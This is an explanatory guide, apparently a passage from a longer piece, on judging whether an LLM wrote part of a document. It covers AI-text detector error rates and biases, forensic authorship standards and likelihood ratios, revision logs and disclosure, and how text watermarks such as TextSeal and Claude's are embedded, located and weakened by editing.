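The 80% and 3% would come from a benchmark, and a detector keeps such rates only on similar texts. A new genre can change them. RACE, for example, dropped from 76% on research papers to 31% on creative writing. A new language can also change them. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes a study in which the same people wrote about the same topics in English and Greek. Attribution was significantly more accurate in English, which the researchers explained by Greek's more complex word forms and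 freer word order. New LLMs and new prompts also produce styles that were not in a detector's training data, and a program trained on long AI passages may miss the short AI insertions that people accept as they write.

A change in how the author used the LLM also matters. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote every abstract, and Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer, then reworked the results. The table covers the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before such LLMs existed.

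| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| LLM improves the prose of the original | 64% | 38% |
| LLM writes a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All LLM versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Someone who asks an LLM to improve an abstract and makes no further changes is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who has an LLM write it and then pays for a humanizer. However, the second row involves more than proofreading, because the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes. The zeros are also uncertain, since a detector that makes no mistakes on 306 texts could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

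Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates of 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues treat this gap as a reason for caution because abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. But neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts, 74 of which were about theology. Greater use of LLMs by recent authors in theology therefore seems a more likely explanation than a bias against theological prose.

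### Who gets wrongly flagged

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors, which dates from 2023. Detectors of the time labelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. False flags became less common when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, and more common when it simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays. This suggested that predictable word choice caused the false flags.

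Comparisons between groups also compare different topics and kinds of writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this by comparing 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers with versions of the same documents corrected by a human editor. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three works. They counted every detector flag on a manuscript from 2018 to 2022 as an error, because LLMs were not yet in wide use. The table shows five of the thirteen detectors.

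| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag the manuscripts and MAGE less likely, although the authors were the same. Park and colleagues ran each detector with its published settings, so a detector that flags everything is probably using a threshold that does not suit academic prose. A flag rate near zero does not show that a detector is accurate, since a detector that rarely flags any text would also have one. All the manuscripts came from non-native speakers, so the study measures how editing affects the detectors, not how much they disadvantage these writers compared with native speakers.

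Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. When every post had exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and some posts may contain AI text. Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said somebody had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers as white and Latino teenagers said so.

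Most of this evidence concerns free or old detectors. Pangram 4.1 made no such mistakes in Desai and colleagues' tests, so anyone who receives a flag needs to know which program and version produced it.

### What a court needs from an expert

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert may testify about authorship. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* sets out the criteria, which come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). The judge considers whether the technique can be tested and has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. According to the review, AI-text detectors raise concerns under these criteria because they wrongly flag non-native writers' work as AI-generated and can be defeated by simple tricks, such as swapping letters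 for lookalikes from another alphabet.

Attribution to a person has a longer record. It relies on the idea of an idiolect, a person's own stable way of using language. In the Unabomber case, twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Each expression is ordinary, but the combination was distinctive. An LLM that polished such a text could remove several of them at once.

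Forensic scientists prefer to express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) gives its logarithm:

$$\text{LLR} = \log \frac{P(E \mid H_p)}{P(E \mid H_d)}$$

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence $E$ is if the candidate wrote the document ($H_p$) with how probable it is if the candidate did not ($H_d$). Most attribution programs produce a similarity score instead, and the paper states that every existing verification method needs a separate calibration step to turn its score into a likelihood ratio.

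Suppose a program compares the section on the bicycle counts with Joel's old reports and gives a score of 0.8. To calibrate the score, an expert runs the program on many pairs of texts with known authors. If about 0.8 is the score for 30% of same-author pairs and 3% of different-author pairs, the likelihood ratio is 10. The probability that Joel wrote the section depends on both this ratio and the other evidence, so it need not be 80%. If the other evidence leaves five equally likely writers, including Joel, the ratio raises the odds on him from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. With twenty equally likely writers, the same ratio raises the odds from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of 34%.

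The two hypotheses are harder to state for a mixed text. If Joel drafted the section and an LLM polished it, "Joel wrote it" and "Joel did not write it" are both misleading. The expert could instead compare "Joel drafted it and an LLM polished it" with "Marta drafted it and an LLM polished it", but would then need to calibrate the method on LLM-polished texts.

### Drafts, logs and disclosure

Style is only indirect evidence of how people wrote a text. Karr and colleagues would use a detector, if at all, as one part of a review that also covers drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation.

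A revision history shows when words entered the document and from which account. If the whole conclusion of the parking report appeared in one edit from Marta's account, she probably pasted it. She might have copied it from a chatbot or from her own notes.

A keystroke log gives finer detail. It can show that Marta spent half an hour typing the conclusion, deleting and rephrasing as she went, which is good evidence that she composed it at the keyboard. The evidence is weaker if she typed the words in order with few corrections, because she could have been copying text from another screen. Logs also record a great deal about a person's working day, and they exist only if somebody turned on logging beforehand.

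The manager may learn more from the chat history with the LLM than from either kind of log, if Marta and Joel will share it. It contains their requests as well as the model's replies, so the manager can see whether Joel asked the model to improve the grammar or to supply an argument.

Authors can disclose things that leave no trace in a file, such as who thought of the recommendation. But disclosure depends on their honesty and memory, and a lack of disclosure is hard to interpret. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, an article by a law firm, explains that the EU's AI Act generally requires disclosure only for AI text published to inform the public on certain topics of public interest. Even then, disclosure isn't required if someone with legal responsibility for publishing the text has given it a genuine, documented review.

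### How a watermark works

A statistical watermark is a different kind of evidence because the LLM's provider adds it deliberately. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several suitable next words and picks one using a random number. A watermarking system derives that number from a secret key and the preceding words, so anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices match it.

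*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta. For each possible next token $v$, the system uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.7 and "overcast" 0.3, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.8. Then "grey" scores $0.5^{1/0.7} = 0.37$ and "overcast" scores $0.8^{1/0.3} = 0.48$, so the model writes "overcast". Over many contexts with these probabilities, it still chooses "grey" 70% of the time, and readers don't notice the watermark.

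To check a text, the detector recomputes the number $R_t$ for each token that appears and adds up the scores:

$$S = -\sum_{t} \ln(1 - R_t)$$

In text without the watermark, each token scores 1 on average. Marked tokens average more, because the system favours high numbers. The false positive rate can therefore be calculated mathematically, and doesn't depend on a writer's vocabulary or first language. When Sander and colleagues checked a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, the simpler form of the test matched its theoretical error rate down to about 1 in 10,000. Predictable words carry little of the mark because the LLM has few alternatives, as when it repeats Joel's figure of 212 bicycles and only one number is correct.

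### Finding the marked passage

Suppose the LLM's conclusion to the parking report has 250 tokens with an average score of 1.2, for a total of 300. An unmarked passage of that length would total 250 on average and would reach 300 only about once in 700 cases. The evidence is weaker over the whole report of 1,000 tokens, because the human-written words add no signal. The expected total is 1,050, compared with 1,000 for unmarked text, and chance alone would produce a total that high about 6% of the time.

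TextSeal deals with dilution by searching for marked passages:

1. It scores every token with the key.
2. It adds up the scores in overlapping windows of 50 tokens, 100, 200 and so on.
3. It keeps the window that chance is least able to explain, sets those tokens aside and searches the rest.
4. It adjusts the result for the number of windows it tried.
5. If the evidence for a watermark is strong enough, it uses a moving average to mark the likely tokens more exactly.

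Step 4 weakens the evidence from any single window. The parking report would have about 80 windows, so even if one matched the conclusion exactly, the adjusted chance of a result that strong in unmarked text would be about 11%. A manager who had decided beforehand to test only the conclusion could use the unadjusted chance of 1 in 700.

Longer passages can still be detected after the adjustment. Sander and colleagues hid 400 marked tokens in human documents of up to 12,000 tokens. A test of the whole text failed beyond about 4,000 tokens, while the search still gave a result that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 cases. When they split the 400 tokens into fragments across an 8,000-token document, the search worked with three fragments but not with five of 80 tokens each. Marked tokens would be even harder to detect in texts that people write by accepting occasional sentences from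 an LLM. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) uses change points, as Li and colleagues did with detection scores, instead of windows.

### What editing does to a watermark

Editing breaks the link between the words and the key, and may leave only scattered traces. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, prove that it is harder to locate such traces than to detect them. In a very long text of $n$ tokens, about $n^{1-p}$ still carry the mark. The exponent $q$ is larger when the model's words are more predictable, and $\alpha$ is larger when it has more rare words to choose from. Apart from borderline cases, it is possible to detect that a mark exists if

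$$\max\{p+q,\; 2p+q-\alpha\} < 1$$

and to pick out some marked tokens with few mistakes only if $p < \alpha$ and $p + q < 1$. With $p = 0.4$, $q = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, a program can detect the mark but cannot locate it. In a text of 10,000 tokens, that corresponds to about 250 marked ones. Finding nearly all the marked tokens without many false picks is impossible at any setting. These limits apply to methods that judge tokens one at a time, so a search that pools neighbouring tokens may do better where the marked words lie together.

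Whether a watermark can still be detected after editing depends mostly on how much of the text was rewritten. *VOW* (2026) found that replacing 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words with synonyms did much less damage to watermarks than paraphrasing did. None of the watermarks it tested was reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Anthropic likewise expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

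PAN added a contest on this problem, *Text Watermarking*, in 2026. Participants receive political speeches and submit a program that marks them by changing the text. The organisers alter the marked speeches in ways the participants don't know in advance, then run each program's detector. The final score is balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of marked and unmarked texts that the detector classifies correctly) multiplied by a measure of similarity to the original speech. PAN's programme lists two entries that work mainly by substituting synonyms.

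The winning program had a balanced accuracy of 0.824 and changed very little of the wording (BLEU 0.948). Another was almost as accurate, at 0.819, but kept little of the original wording (BLEU 0.071). The baseline scored 0.720. If the winner is right about 82.4% of both marked and unmarked texts, and 100 of 1,000 texts carry its mark, it will flag about 241 texts, of which about 158 will be unmarked. Programs in the contest only had to decide whether a text carries a mark, so the results don't show whether they can find a marked passage in a longer document.

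Because these programs work on existing text, people can use them too. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that the programs could authenticate any kind of writing, so Marta could in principle mark her own section before sending it to Joel. The contest is meant to measure whether such a mark would still be there after he edited the section.

### What a found or missing watermark shows

A watermark shows that a particular model probably chose many of the words. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark in every sentence, even if a person wrote the original. If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, there may be too few new words to detect the watermark.

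A missing mark is weaker evidence than a detected one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the usual reasons a mark is missing: the passage is short, someone has paraphrased it or mixed it into other writing, or it came from an unsupported model. A text from another company's model would not carry Claude's mark. Only eligible organisations, including regulators, media and educational bodies, can request access to the detector, so a university may be able to run a test that the council cannot.

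| Evidence | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Style or AI-text detection | The text resembles a person's or a model's writing | Chance resemblance, editing, an unfamiliar genre |
| Drafts and revision history | When words entered the file, and from which account | Pasted text, shared accounts |
| Keystroke log | Somebody typed the words there | Retyping from another screen |
| Disclosure | Who supplied ideas as well as wording | Forgetting, lying |
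| Watermark | A particular model probably chose many of the words | Translation or heavy editing of human work |

### An order of work

1. Write down the question and the rule that applies. "Did an LLM write the conclusion?" and "Did anyone break the ban?" need different evidence. This guards against answering one question and acting on the other.
2. Save the original file, drafts and histories before anyone edits them further. A copy in the council's house style may have lost the clues that a test needs.
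3. Ask the authors how they wrote the text. This guards against treating permitted help as misconduct, and their account gives the later steps something to check.
4. Try the method on known texts of the same kind, such as old council reports with and without an added LLM conclusion. This guards against relying on a benchmark score that does not transfer.
5. Choose the passages, the threshold and the number of tests in advance. Otherwise the analyst may pick out whichever of forty sentences happened to get a flag.
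6. Convert the score into a likelihood ratio, and combine it with a range of plausible starting odds. This guards against reading a score as the probability of guilt.
7. Look for other explanations, such as a second language, a standard template, a colleague's edits or translated notes, and compare them with the drafts and logs. This guards against stopping at the first explanation that fits.
8. Report each passage separately, with the program's version, its error rates on similar texts and the questions that remain open. This keeps a finding about ten sentences from becoming a verdict on the whole document or on both of its authors.

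For the parking report, the manager might write: "The conclusion was pasted into the file all at once from Marta's account. We chose that passage before running a watermark test on it, and about one in 700 unmarked passages would score at least as high. Neither finding shows who asked for the text, or whether the model wrote the conclusion itself or reworked Marta's notes."
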